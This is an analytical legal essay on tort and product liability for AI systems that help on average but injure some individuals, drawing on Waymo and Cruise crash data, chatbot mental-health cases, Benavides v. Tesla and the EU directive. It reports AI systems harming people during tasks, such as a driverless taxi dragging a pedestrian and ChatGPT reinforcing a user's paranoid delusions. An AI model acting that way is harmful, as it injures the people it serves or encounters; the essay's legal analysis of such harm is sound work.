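# Liability for AI systems that help on average but injure some people

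## How an AI system can help on average and still injure people

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets an injured person claim money from whoever is legally responsible for the injury. Courts apply it to one claimant at a time, but the case for an AI system usually rests on totals, such as fewer crashes or missed diagnoses than when people do the same work. A system has a net benefit if injuries are fewer or less serious in total with it than without it. It can have a net benefit and still injure someone who would otherwise have been safe. Courts then have to decide whether that person has a claim, what would prove it and how much the developer owes.

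In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then started moving again to pull over and dragged her down the street. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman suggests that an inattentive human might also have missed what was happening in the next lane, and that the taxi braked about as well as a human who reacted only once the pedestrian was in front of the car. But no human driver would have dragged her, because anyone would have remembered running over a person seconds earlier. Cruise was claiming far lower crash rates than human ride-hail drivers. If that claim was right, some people in San Francisco avoided a crash because Cruise's cars were on the road, but this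 pedestrian suffered injuries that she would not have suffered with a human driving the taxi.

### Four groups behind one average

In a made-up example, one million people use a system, and serious injuries among them fall from 100 to 60, a net benefit of 40. The system may have prevented 40 injuries and caused none, or it may have prevented more than 40 and caused some of the 60 that occurred.

The million users fall into four groups, according to each person's outcome with the system and the outcome he or she would have had without it. The table shows the size of each group under three assumptions about how many of the 60 injuries the system caused.

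| Group | Without the system | With the system | System causes 0 injuries | System causes 20 | System causes 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured either way | injured | injured | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Saved by the system | injured | safe | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Injured by the system | safe | injured | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Safe either way | safe | safe | 999,900 | 999,880 | 999,840 |

Every column produces the same totals. The 100 injuries without the system are the people injured either way plus the people saved. The 60 injuries with it are the people injured either way plus the people injured by the system. Subtract one from the other and the people injured either way drop out:

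saved − injured by the system = 100 − 60 = 40

So the totals show the difference between the number of people the system spared and the number it injured, but not either number. Even a randomized experiment would yield only the two totals, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system. The share harmed, meaning the fraction of people whom the system made worse off, could be as low as zero or as high as 60 in a million, though further data about the users can sometimes narrow that range. If we pick one of the 60 injured people at random, the chance that this person would have escaped injury without the system is zero under the first assumption, one in three under the middle one and 100% under the last.

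Koopman offers an extreme thought experiment in which driverless cars cut road deaths from 40,000 to 40, but all 40 deaths are horrific and of a kind that a human driver would never have caused. If none of those 40 people would have died otherwise, the cars have saved 40,000 people and killed 40 others. Koopman does not expect things to turn out this badly, but it is arithmetically possible.

The people saved are also much harder to identify than the people injured. When a driverless car does not hit a pedestrian, nothing distinguishes her from the pedestrians whom a human driver would also have missed. In the middle column of the table, the 60 people saved are among the 999,940 users to whom nothing happened. The 60 injured people have names and medical records, but the records may not show which 20 of them the system injured unless the event left evidence of its own, as the dragging in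 San Francisco did. Koopman expects people to judge driverless cars one crash at a time, by asking whether they would have avoided that crash themselves, with "essentially no credit awarded for other avoided losses."

All of these counts depend on what one assumes would have happened instead. The comparison could be no AI, a human doing the task, or a safer version of the same system, and the choice can move people from one group to another. For example, someone hurt in a collision with a driverless taxi would almost certainly have been fine that day in a city that never had such taxis, because a collision needs two parties to reach the same spot in the same second. Compared with that city, nearly all the injured count as injured by the system, and nearly everyone who would have had a crash there counts as saved. If the comparison is instead a human driver taking over the taxi a few seconds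 before impact, some collisions were already unavoidable, and the people hurt in them count as injured either way.

### What a claimant has to prove

A tort claim normally has four parts. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty, usually to take reasonable care. The defendant must have breached that duty or, in a product claim, the product must have been defective. The breach or defect must have caused the injury, which courts mostly test by asking whether the injury would have happened anyway. And the claimant must have suffered a loss that the law compensates. The usual civil standard of proof is "more likely than not", a probability above 50%. In the running example, if a court knew nothing else about an injured user, the probability that the system caused that user's injury would exceed 50% only if the system was responsible for more than 30 of the 60 injuries. Whether this kind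 of arithmetic should count as proof at all has long been disputed.

In a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if nobody was careless, but the claimant still has to prove causation and loss.

Product liability, the body of rules for makers and sellers of products, borrows from both negligence and strict liability. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, lists the three defects that courts recognize. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one copy of the product, such as a soda bottle that explodes, and the maker is strictly liable for it. A design defect is a flaw in the plan that every copy shares. Courts look for one by asking what consumers would expect or by weighing risk against utility. The risk-utility test comes down to whether a reasonable alternative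 design would have made the product reasonably safe. The third defect is a failure to warn. Self-driving cars in a fleet generally run the same software, so a driving error looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect.

Which of these bodies of law applies depends largely on whether a human is still involved in the decision. When a car drives itself, there is no careless driver to sue, so most scholars expect injured people to sue the manufacturer instead. When a doctor consults a diagnostic tool, the claim is still ordinary malpractice, a form of negligence. Selbst argues that in such cases AI may reduce injuries while preventing those who are still injured from recovering damages for negligence.

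His example is a diagnostic tool that is more accurate than doctors overall, with a large improvement for men and a very small one for women. A doctor who does not know about this gap relies on a wrong output, and a woman dies of a condition that a reasonable doctor would have caught. Without the tool, her family would have had an easy malpractice case. With it, the doctor was not careless, since by assumption the tool beats doctors for both sexes and she had no way to tell which of its outputs were wrong. About as many women are misdiagnosed as before, but they have lost their malpractice claim. The argument covers claims against the tool's user and leaves open whether the family could sue the company that built it.

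### Driverless cars

The driverless taxis run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, have the best safety numbers of any AI system that helps on average but still injures people. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), published by Fortune in November, reports Waymo's claim of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Waymo's safety data page gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, against a human benchmark of 3.77. Waymo calculates that this amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, the reduction is 95%, or 55 crashes.

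Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police records in the places where it operates. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and then raises the resulting figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that last adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

An outside study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate and its rate of all police-reportable crashes was 68% below. The rate of police-reportable crashes was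 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's later figures for Austin, which count only injury crashes, show a reduction of 84%.

There are gaps in all this, and a claimant's lawyer would go looking for them:

- Waymo does not have enough miles yet to compare deaths separately.
- The comparison stops at surface streets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. They are also where regulators have stepped in: on November 11, 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after three of its cars entered a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo says nobody was hurt.
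- The cars often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that crashes in which an airbag deployed, in any vehicle, are down by the same 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the Waymo.
- The software keeps changing. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. Waymo's mileage has grown so fast that recent miles dominate the total, which helps with the average but not with a claim about one particular release.

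None of this seems likely to overturn the basic finding that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes on surface streets than the average human driver.

The average for human drivers, however, includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo chose this benchmark because it wanted to measure the effect on the status quo. In other work, it compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but it has no crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition.

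The same four groups apply here, with crashes in place of people. At 0.67 per million miles, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes. Anywhere from none to all of these would not have happened with human drivers, so the number of crashes prevented could correspondingly be anywhere from 841 to 1,023.

The mix of crashes has changed as well. The benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes at intersections, and Waymo had 15. It predicts 169 rear-end injury crashes, and Waymo had 88. Rear-end collisions therefore make up more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo sorts by type, compared with about a sixth of the benchmark's. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often. So the Waymo was probably the car in front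 in most of these 88 crashes. If it braked where a human would not have, the driver behind might not have hit a human-driven car. But rear-end crashes fell too, like every other type on Waymo's list, and the counts are as consistent with the cars having caused no new injuries as with their having caused dozens.

### Chatbots and people in distress

It is fairly clear how many people use chatbots for mental health support, but almost nothing else about this use is clear. Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support or other help with their mental health, according to a study summarized on the medical news site Healio in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026). Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half have done so. Almost one in five adolescents ask chatbots for mental health advice, according to *AI Chatbots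 Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026). Most young people in the research behind NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) said they used chatbots for homework and when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious.

The most direct data on people in danger come from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, with some overlap between the groups. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the weekly numbers at 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania.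 OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, which would raise the number with signs of suicidal planning to about 1.35 million if that share has held. These figures count people who were already in trouble or seemed to be, and don't measure whether ChatGPT harmed or helped them.

Most of the evidence of benefit comes from users' own reports. *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, an opinion piece by Miers and Yeh against holding developers liable, cites a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. It also cites a survey of people aged 12 to 21 in which 13% had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those users had found it helpful. Unusually for people an AI system may have saved, the 30 Replika users can identify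 themselves. They may well be right about what would have happened without the chatbot, but their accounts are still beliefs. A survey of users also cannot reach anyone who died.

But some individual cases have ended in death. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) lists several: a 16-year-old Californian whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide, a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions, and a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT for help with her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage the woman to kill herself, but it did not alert anyone either, which a human therapist would have had to do. This looks like a serious failure if she would otherwise have confided in a therapist, but it made no difference if she would otherwise have written in a notebook. Miers and Yeh point out that nearly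 half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help, so for many users the notebook is the realistic comparison.

OpenAI can compare versions of its own system. On a test of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared it with the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesired answers in such conversations. A claimant could use these results to argue that a safer design was possible. However, they measure what the model wrote, not what happened to anyone afterwards, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

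No figure exists for the net effect of general-purpose chatbots on suicide or serious self-harm. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in which more people said chatbots hurt than help those who seek social and mental health support from them, but the respondents do not know the net effect either. Waymo can divide crashes by miles and compare the rate with decades of police records. Chatbots have no such benchmark, and comparing users with non-users would mislead because people in distress are more likely to seek out a chatbot. In the terms of the running example, we do not know the 100 or the 60, or even which is larger.

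## Whether a net benefit defeats a claim

A net benefit usually does not defeat a claim. A developer who argues that its system reduces total injuries is comparing it with having no such system, or with humans doing the same work. In most claims about a product's design, however, courts compare the product with a safer version of itself, so a system can be far safer than the people it replaces and still do badly.

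The Cruise collision in San Francisco shows that a claim can depend on what the AI system is compared with. Koopman notes that the taxi had time to stop before it hit the pedestrian, but only if it reacted faster than an alert human would have. It did almost all of its braking after the impact. The taxi arguably did no worse than a human driver would have until it began to drag her. But a driverless taxi that reacted as quickly as a computer can would have stopped in time, so by that standard she could try to claim for the injuries from the first impact too. If no taxi had been there, she would have landed on empty road or in front of another car.

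### Risk against utility

The American Law Institute publishes Restatements, which summarize US law and carry weight with judges. Under the version of the design-defect test that it adopted in 1997, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe." The test works roughly like this:

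1. The claimant identifies the feature that led to the injury and proposes a specific change.
2. The claimant shows that the developer could have made the change when it sold the product. In Florida, for example, juries must consider the technical knowledge that existed at the time of manufacture, not at the time of the injury.
3. The claimant shows that the change would have prevented this injury or made it less serious.
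4. The jury weighs everything else the change would have done, including its cost, any loss of usefulness and any new dangers.

Suppose the developer of the made-up system that cuts serious injuries among a million users from 100 to 60 had considered two changes before release.

| Version | Serious injuries |
|---|---|
| No system | 100 |
| System as sold | 60 |
| With change A, which prevents 15 injuries and causes none | 45 |
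| With change B, which prevents 10 injuries and causes 14 others | 64 |

The developer will want to talk about the 40 injuries that the system prevents on balance. But someone who would have been safe with change A will talk about the other 15:

developer's argument: 100 − 60 = 40

design-defect test: 60 − 45 = 15, weighed against the cost of change A

Only the developer's argument uses the figure of 100 injuries without the system. If avoiding a serious injury is worth $1 million and change A costs $3 million, the developer saved $3 million by forgoing a change worth $15 million in avoided injuries, and the design looks defective. It would look just as defective if there had been 1,000 injuries without the system.

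Change B, by contrast, would have spared ten of the injured but raised the total to 64. Under the Restatement's commentary, an alternative that would have helped the claimant is not enough if it would have introduced other dangers that were as bad or worse. Totals can therefore defeat a design claim, but they have to be totals for different versions of the product. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is relative to human drivers, so it does not rebut a claim that last month's software should have braked earlier. To rebut that claim, Waymo would need test results for the software it decided not to release.

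Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, doubt that juries will do this weighing well. After a crash, the claimant's expert can almost always name an adjustment that would have prevented it, and the cost of that adjustment will look small beside a death. Before the crash, the developer had an almost unlimited number of small improvements to choose from and did not know which one would matter. They predict that manufacturers will nearly always lose when the dispute is over slightly different versions of the same system. They think the defense is much stronger if the problem came from a trade-off inherent in the safer technology and the developer could not easily have foreseen or fixed it.

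Software probably makes the hindsight problem worse. A developer often patches its system soon after an accident, and the patch is a ready-made alternative design. Federal courts generally do not let claimants use a later fix to prove that the earlier design was defective, though they can admit it if the developer disputes that the fix was feasible. Even without the patch, an expert can often rerun the crash in simulation with one setting changed. The result is good evidence that the change would have helped this claimant, but it does not show how the change would have affected other users.

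Whether a product is better than nothing is the central question only when a claimant proposes no safer version and argues that nobody should have sold the product at all. A developer who can prove a net benefit has a very good answer to that argument. In 1983 New Jersey's highest court let a claimant make it about an above-ground swimming pool, but the state's legislature soon restricted it, and US courts rarely accept it. Few claimants will rely on it against AI developers, because almost any AI system could have had another warning, a lower speed or a narrower set of users.

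### What an ordinary consumer would expect

Some states use a different test, or let claimants choose. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it turns out to be less safe than ordinary consumers expect, whether they use it as the maker intended or in some other way that the maker should have foreseen. The claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design. Marchant and Lindor wrote in 2012 that this test was losing favor in many states and that lawyers generally considered it a poor fit for technical evidence. But Florida's highest court endorsed it in 2015, and it played a large part in the most important trial so far over an automated car.

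A net benefit matters under this test only if it affects what people expect, and it can hurt the developer. If the public knows that driverless cars sometimes brake for no reason, a jury might decide that an unnecessary stop is within ordinary expectations. But if a developer advertises its system as much safer than a human driver, people will expect it not to do things that no human would do.

This test is close to the crash-by-crash judgment that Koopman expects from the public, and he points out that most people think they drive better than average. Jurors deciding what an ordinary consumer expects may find it hard to reason in any other way. They would then compare the system with a good human driver on that one occasion, which is a stricter standard than the average human driver over millions of miles.

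### The exception for prescription drugs

The law does let a benefit to some people defeat claims by others when a product is "unavoidably unsafe." The older version of this rule is comment k, a note in the 1965 Restatement. Its main example is the rabies vaccine, which at the time could cause serious harm but was given to people who might otherwise die of rabies. Under comment k, such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives a proper warning. Some states came to apply this rule to all prescription drugs, while others require the manufacturer to show, for each drug, that the danger was unavoidable.

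Under section 6(c) of the newer Restatement, a prescription drug or medical device has a defective design only if reasonable health-care providers who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients. Suppose a drug helps one patient in ten, whom doctors can identify by a blood test, and harms the other nine. Its design is not defective, because doctors would still prescribe it to the patients it helps. The other nine cannot win a design claim, even if the drug does more harm than good overall. They can still sue over a contaminated batch or a bad warning, and they may have a malpractice claim against a doctor who ignored the blood test.

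Section 6(c) requires only that a drug benefit some patients, not that it have a net benefit, and relies on doctors to keep the drug from everyone else. Courts have been unenthusiastic about this rule. Nebraska's highest court refused to adopt it in 2000, partly because it would treat a cosmetic drug with terrible side effects the same way as a drug for a deadly disease.

Three things justify the exception, and most AI systems lack all of them:

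- A chemist usually cannot remove a drug's side effect without making a different drug. A developer can change an AI system after release and often does, as OpenAI did when it updated how GPT-5 handles conversations about self-harm.
- A doctor decides who gets a prescription drug. Nobody prescribes a general-purpose chatbot, and the pedestrian in front of a driverless taxi did not choose it or talk to anyone about its risks.
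- A drug company cannot make a pill that works only for the right patients. The developer of a chatbot can try to estimate a user's age, switch off certain features for minors or end a conversation that has become dangerous. These controls make mistakes, but each of them is a possible alternative design.

The best counterargument is that AI systems are harder to fix than they look. Retraining a model to refuse more requests about self-harm may also make it refuse people who wanted help finding a therapist. If every available change moves harm from one group to another, the system starts to resemble a drug with a side effect. But the ordinary test already covers this case, which is change B in the table, so a developer who can prove the trade-off doesn't need a special exemption. Developers shouldn't get an exemption without that proof.

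The exception fits best where the original reasons for it still apply. A diagnostic program available only by prescription may fall within the wording of section 6(c), which covers prescription devices as well as drugs. Even then, a court might hesitate to apply the exception if the developer could have changed a few lines of code to restrict the program to the patients it helps.

### Judging the fleet or the crash

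In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), the tort scholar Mark Geistfeld made the best-known case for giving driverless cars credit for their overall record. When a human driver causes a crash, we can ask what that person did wrong on that occasion, but a driverless fleet shares one program, which the manufacturer tests in a huge number of situations before release. Geistfeld therefore judges the design by how the program drives in general. In his view, if it performs well enough overall, a crash that happens while everything is working as intended doesn't show that the design was defective.

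The threshold associated with the proposal is a crash rate at most half that of a conventional vehicle. This is a suggestion for what the law could require, and the ordinary risk-utility test contains no such number. By Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, its cars would easily meet the threshold.

Under Geistfeld's proposal, the manufacturer would still be strictly liable for faulty hardware and programming errors, and in most cases for crashes that hackers cause. It would have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by telling them what the car costs to insure. It would also have to give the safety of people outside the car the same weight as the safety of people inside it.

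A programming error is hard to distinguish from the limits of a program that works as intended. Pulling over is normally sensible after a crash, and Cruise's taxi did it because it had lost track of the person underneath it. We could call that a bug, in which case Cruise pays regardless of its safety record, or a rare failure of a generally good driving system, in which case the record might protect it. Much of the proposal's practical effect therefore depends on who classifies the failure.

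The threshold also gives manufacturers no reason to improve cars that already pass it. Suppose a manufacturer's cars have one-fifth of the human crash rate, and its engineers find a cheap change that would reduce this to one-tenth. The cars would pass the test with or without the change. Being twice as safe as human drivers will also mean less as human drivers become less common. A threshold that rises with the best available system would fix both problems, but it would bring back the comparison with a safer version that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

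*Autonomous Vehicles, Technological Progress, and the Scope Problem in Products Liability* (Journal of Tort Law, 2019) argues, by contrast, that the relative safety of driverless cars should not affect whether manufacturers are liable for crashes. Courts have generally refused to call old cars defective just because they lack the latest safety features. They have also refused to excuse the makers of newer cars just because those cars are safer overall. So a conventional car is not defective for relying on a human driver, and the maker of a driverless car is not immune when a defect in the car injures someone. On this view, product liability exists to compensate people whom defective products have wronged, even where another rule would produce better results overall.

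This seems right as a description of how courts treat comparisons between generations of cars. But some comparison must still matter, because a court has to measure a defect against something. Geistfeld and the 2019 article agree that a manufacturer should pay for a plain malfunction, but they disagree about crashes in which the software worked as designed and someone was still hurt. For those crashes, I think comparing the software with a feasible safer version is better than using a fixed threshold or no comparison, though it is also the most expensive approach to litigate.

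Koopman also objects to relying on totals because other things matter besides net risk. One is risk transfer, in which the danger moves to different people. For example, in a city with 100 road deaths a year, driverless cars might cut deaths among people in cars from 80 to 30 but raise deaths among cyclists from 20 to 30. The total would fall to 60, but the additional cyclists killed did not buy the cars or ride in them, and the gain in passenger safety is a weak answer to their families. Marchant and Lindor make the related point that even if a court enforced an owner's waiver accepting the risks, it would not bind people in other vehicles.

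### What courts have done with safety totals

Courts were dealing with products that help on average long before AI, and Marchant and Lindor collect examples. A Missouri court upheld an $8.5 million verdict for a person who caught paralytic polio from an oral vaccine, although the vaccine indisputably benefited the public. A Texas jury awarded $18.5 million to a woman and her family after the passenger airbag in a General Motors vehicle failed to deploy. No regulation required that airbag at the time, so the company could have avoided this claim by leaving it out.

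The closest precedent for a developer with good statistics is probably the litigation over GM's C/K pickup trucks in the 1990s. GM had put the fuel tanks on the sides, outside the frame, and claimants said this caused deadly fires in side impacts. GM answered that the trucks protected people in crashes better than most vehicles on the road. It argued that even if the trucks were slightly worse in side impacts, their rate of fire deaths across all types of crash was equal or lower. Moving the tanks would have reduced the danger at the sides of the truck and increased it elsewhere.

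This was a reasonable argument under the risk-utility test, since it compared different positions for the same tank, but it did not persuade juries. In the best-known case, a Georgia jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the claimant. An appeals court reversed the verdict and ordered a new trial, so the case is better evidence of how jurors react than of what the law requires. Marchant and Lindor connect the reaction to research on "betrayal aversion," the strong anger people feel when a safety device injures them, even if it makes them safer overall.

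Courts sometimes keep overall accident statistics from the jury. In lawsuits over all-terrain vehicles, manufacturers wanted to use such statistics to show that riding the vehicles was no more dangerous than riding snowmobiles or motorcycles. Courts generally excluded the comparisons as irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial. Wisconsin's highest court overturned a verdict for Honda in 1995 because the jury had heard such evidence. But if the claimants introduce accident statistics, the manufacturer can usually respond with comparisons. That happened in an Alaska case, where the claimants won but still appealed, apparently because they thought the comparisons had reduced their damages.

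These figures compared one activity with another. Data comparing two releases of the same driving software would be much closer to the design question and should be easier to admit. A claimant who opens with a chart of a developer's crashes can expect the developer to present the number of miles its vehicles drove.

### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the most important test of these arguments in a case about automated driving, although the car was not driverless. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using it in a Model S near Key Largo, Florida. He had pressed the accelerator to go 62 miles per hour, above Autopilot's 45-mile-per-hour limit for that road, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides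 Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, including once on that trip. After a lockout, he would often pull over, put the car in park, shift back into drive and resume Autopilot.

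The claimants proposed several safer versions of the system. Tesla could have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for (geofencing), monitored drivers more closely, or locked them out for longer. One of the claimants' experts suggested a one-week lockout after three forced disengagements. The claimants also said that the car should have braked or sounded an alarm in response to what it had detected. Judge Beth Bloom ruled before trial that a jury could find Autopilot defective either because drivers could use it on unsuitable roads or because it did too little to keep them attentive, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

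Claims about overall safety served mainly as evidence against Tesla in this case. The company had published a report purporting to show that its cars were far safer with Autopilot than without it. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that Autopilot was already safer than human drivers and would have saved about half a million people if it had been available everywhere. The claimants argued that statements like these led ordinary consumers to expect Autopilot to protect them when they were careless. The judge excluded statements that were clearly about future or fully self-driving cars, but let the jury consider more general ones about Autopilot when deciding what consumers would have expected. McGee did not think that Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car.

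Tesla made its net-benefit argument in terms of the risk-utility test. In its motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) said that the claimants had never shown that geofencing would make Autopilot safer overall, only that it might have helped in McGee's case. Tesla argued that restricting Autopilot would have taken a safety feature away from careful drivers on other roads. It also argued that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more stops for things that were not there, and that some of those stops would have led to collisions. On this argument, all the proposed changes were like change B in the table.

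This argument is strongest on braking. Tesla's expert had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from the same model year to show that no car of the time would have avoided the crash. The judge admitted the nighttime tests but excluded a set of daytime tests at 25 miles per hour as too unlike the accident. Tesla also said that only one car on the market had geofencing, a Cadillac that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The argument is much weaker on longer lockouts, because suspending Autopilot for a week for someone who keeps ignoring its warnings takes almost nothing away from drivers who pay attention.

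Longer lockouts raised a different problem, causation. The claimants' experts conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone without Autopilot and that drivers without it also run that stop sign. One of them thought that the restrictions Tesla introduced in a later recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended from Autopilot that day. Tesla called this speculation, and the opinion does depend on a guess about how McGee would have driven home under those restrictions.

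In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, concluding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

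Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July 2026. That month, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. Several business groups also filed one, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), in which they argued that the verdict punishes Tesla for leaving out features that no consumer would have expected and that would have made the car less safe.

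This verdict supports only limited conclusions. The jury could have relied on any of several design theories or on inadequate warnings, and Tesla complains that nobody can tell which. The trial also did not establish that Autopilot had a net benefit. The case does show that a company's statements about overall safety will not keep a design case from a jury, and that claimants may quote those statements themselves. A case against Waymo would differ because Waymo has much better data and there would be no distracted driver to take two-thirds of the blame.

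### Uneven benefits and the duty to use AI

The comparison case also determines whether a court notices that a system helps some groups much more than others. Suppose doctors miss a disease in 100 of every 1,000 men and 100 of every 1,000 women who have it, while Selbst's diagnostic tool misses it in 40 men and 98 women. The total falls by 62, from 200 to 138, but men account for 60 of the 62. Doctors might also have diagnosed some of the 98 women the tool misses.

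Someone suing the developer on behalf of one of those women would need to point to a safer version of the tool. A version restricted to men would not be safer, because doctors would then miss 100 women instead of 98. A version trained on more data from women might be, if the data existed and the extra accuracy did not make the tool too much worse in other ways. A warning could also help, because if the developer had told Selbst's doctor about the gap, she would have had a reason to check the tool's results for women more closely, and a patient could blame her if she didn't. So a product claim can cover some of the injuries that negligence law misses, but the claimant has to find out how the tool performs for people like her, and the developer may be the only one who knows.

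The opposite question is whether a doctor is negligent for not using a tool that is better on average. Amelie Sophie Berz argues in Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* that, under English law, a tool's statistical superiority is not enough to create a duty to use it. English courts decide what care is reasonable by weighing the size of the risk, the seriousness of the harm, the cost of precautions and the usefulness of what the defendant was doing. A doctor may know how a tool performed in testing without knowing whether the test patients resembled her own. She also has to compare the tool with her own judgment, and she can't work out how good that is from the average doctor's error rate.

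Berz separates a duty to use a tool from a duty to follow it. Doctors would normally need information about a tool's training data, design and known limits before they had a duty to use it, and some explanation of how it reached a particular result before they had a duty to follow that result. Official guidance could make up for some of the missing information. If a body such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence examined a tool and recommended it for certain patients, a doctor would have less excuse for ignoring it.

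If a tool's good average results do not prove that a doctor was careless in rejecting it, then for roughly the same reason they should not prove that the developer's design was reasonable in every case where the tool fails. The average is relevant in both situations, but a court also needs to know how the tool performs for patients like the one who was injured and what else the defendant could have done.

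### The European Union's revised directive

The European Union is about to replace its 1985 product liability rules. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can be compensated for medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury. The 1985 rules still govern older products, but a software update that substantially modifies a product can bring it under the new ones.

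Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is closer to the consumer-expectations test than to risk against utility, although what matters is the safety the public is entitled to expect, not what any one user hoped for. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, and several of those on the directive's list matter for AI:

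- the product's ability to keep learning after release
- the specific needs of the users it is intended for
- for a product whose purpose is to prevent harm, any failure to do so

The last of these could count against a company that sells its system mainly as a safety improvement. The directive also helps developers by providing that a product is not defective merely because a better product or version exists or comes out later. Claimants can still point to an alternative design, but they must show more than that the next release was safer.

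The list leaves open whether a net benefit counts, and English judges disagreed on that question under the 1985 directive, which used almost the same definition. In 2001 the High Court held that blood infected with hepatitis C was defective, even though transfusions save lives and nobody could have detected the virus in each bag at the time. The court reasoned that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, so it did not matter that the risk was unavoidable. Later judges, in cases about artificial hips, thought a product's benefits could be relevant. A developer's evidence that its system helps on average would be nearly useless as a defense under the first approach, but a court could weigh it with the other circumstances under the second.

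The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but national courts must presume a defect in three situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

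Once there is a defect, courts must also presume causation if the damage is of a kind that typically results from it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can get a presumption on that point. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A strong overall safety record might help, but if the claimant's car drove through a red light in clear weather, the company will need to explain that event.

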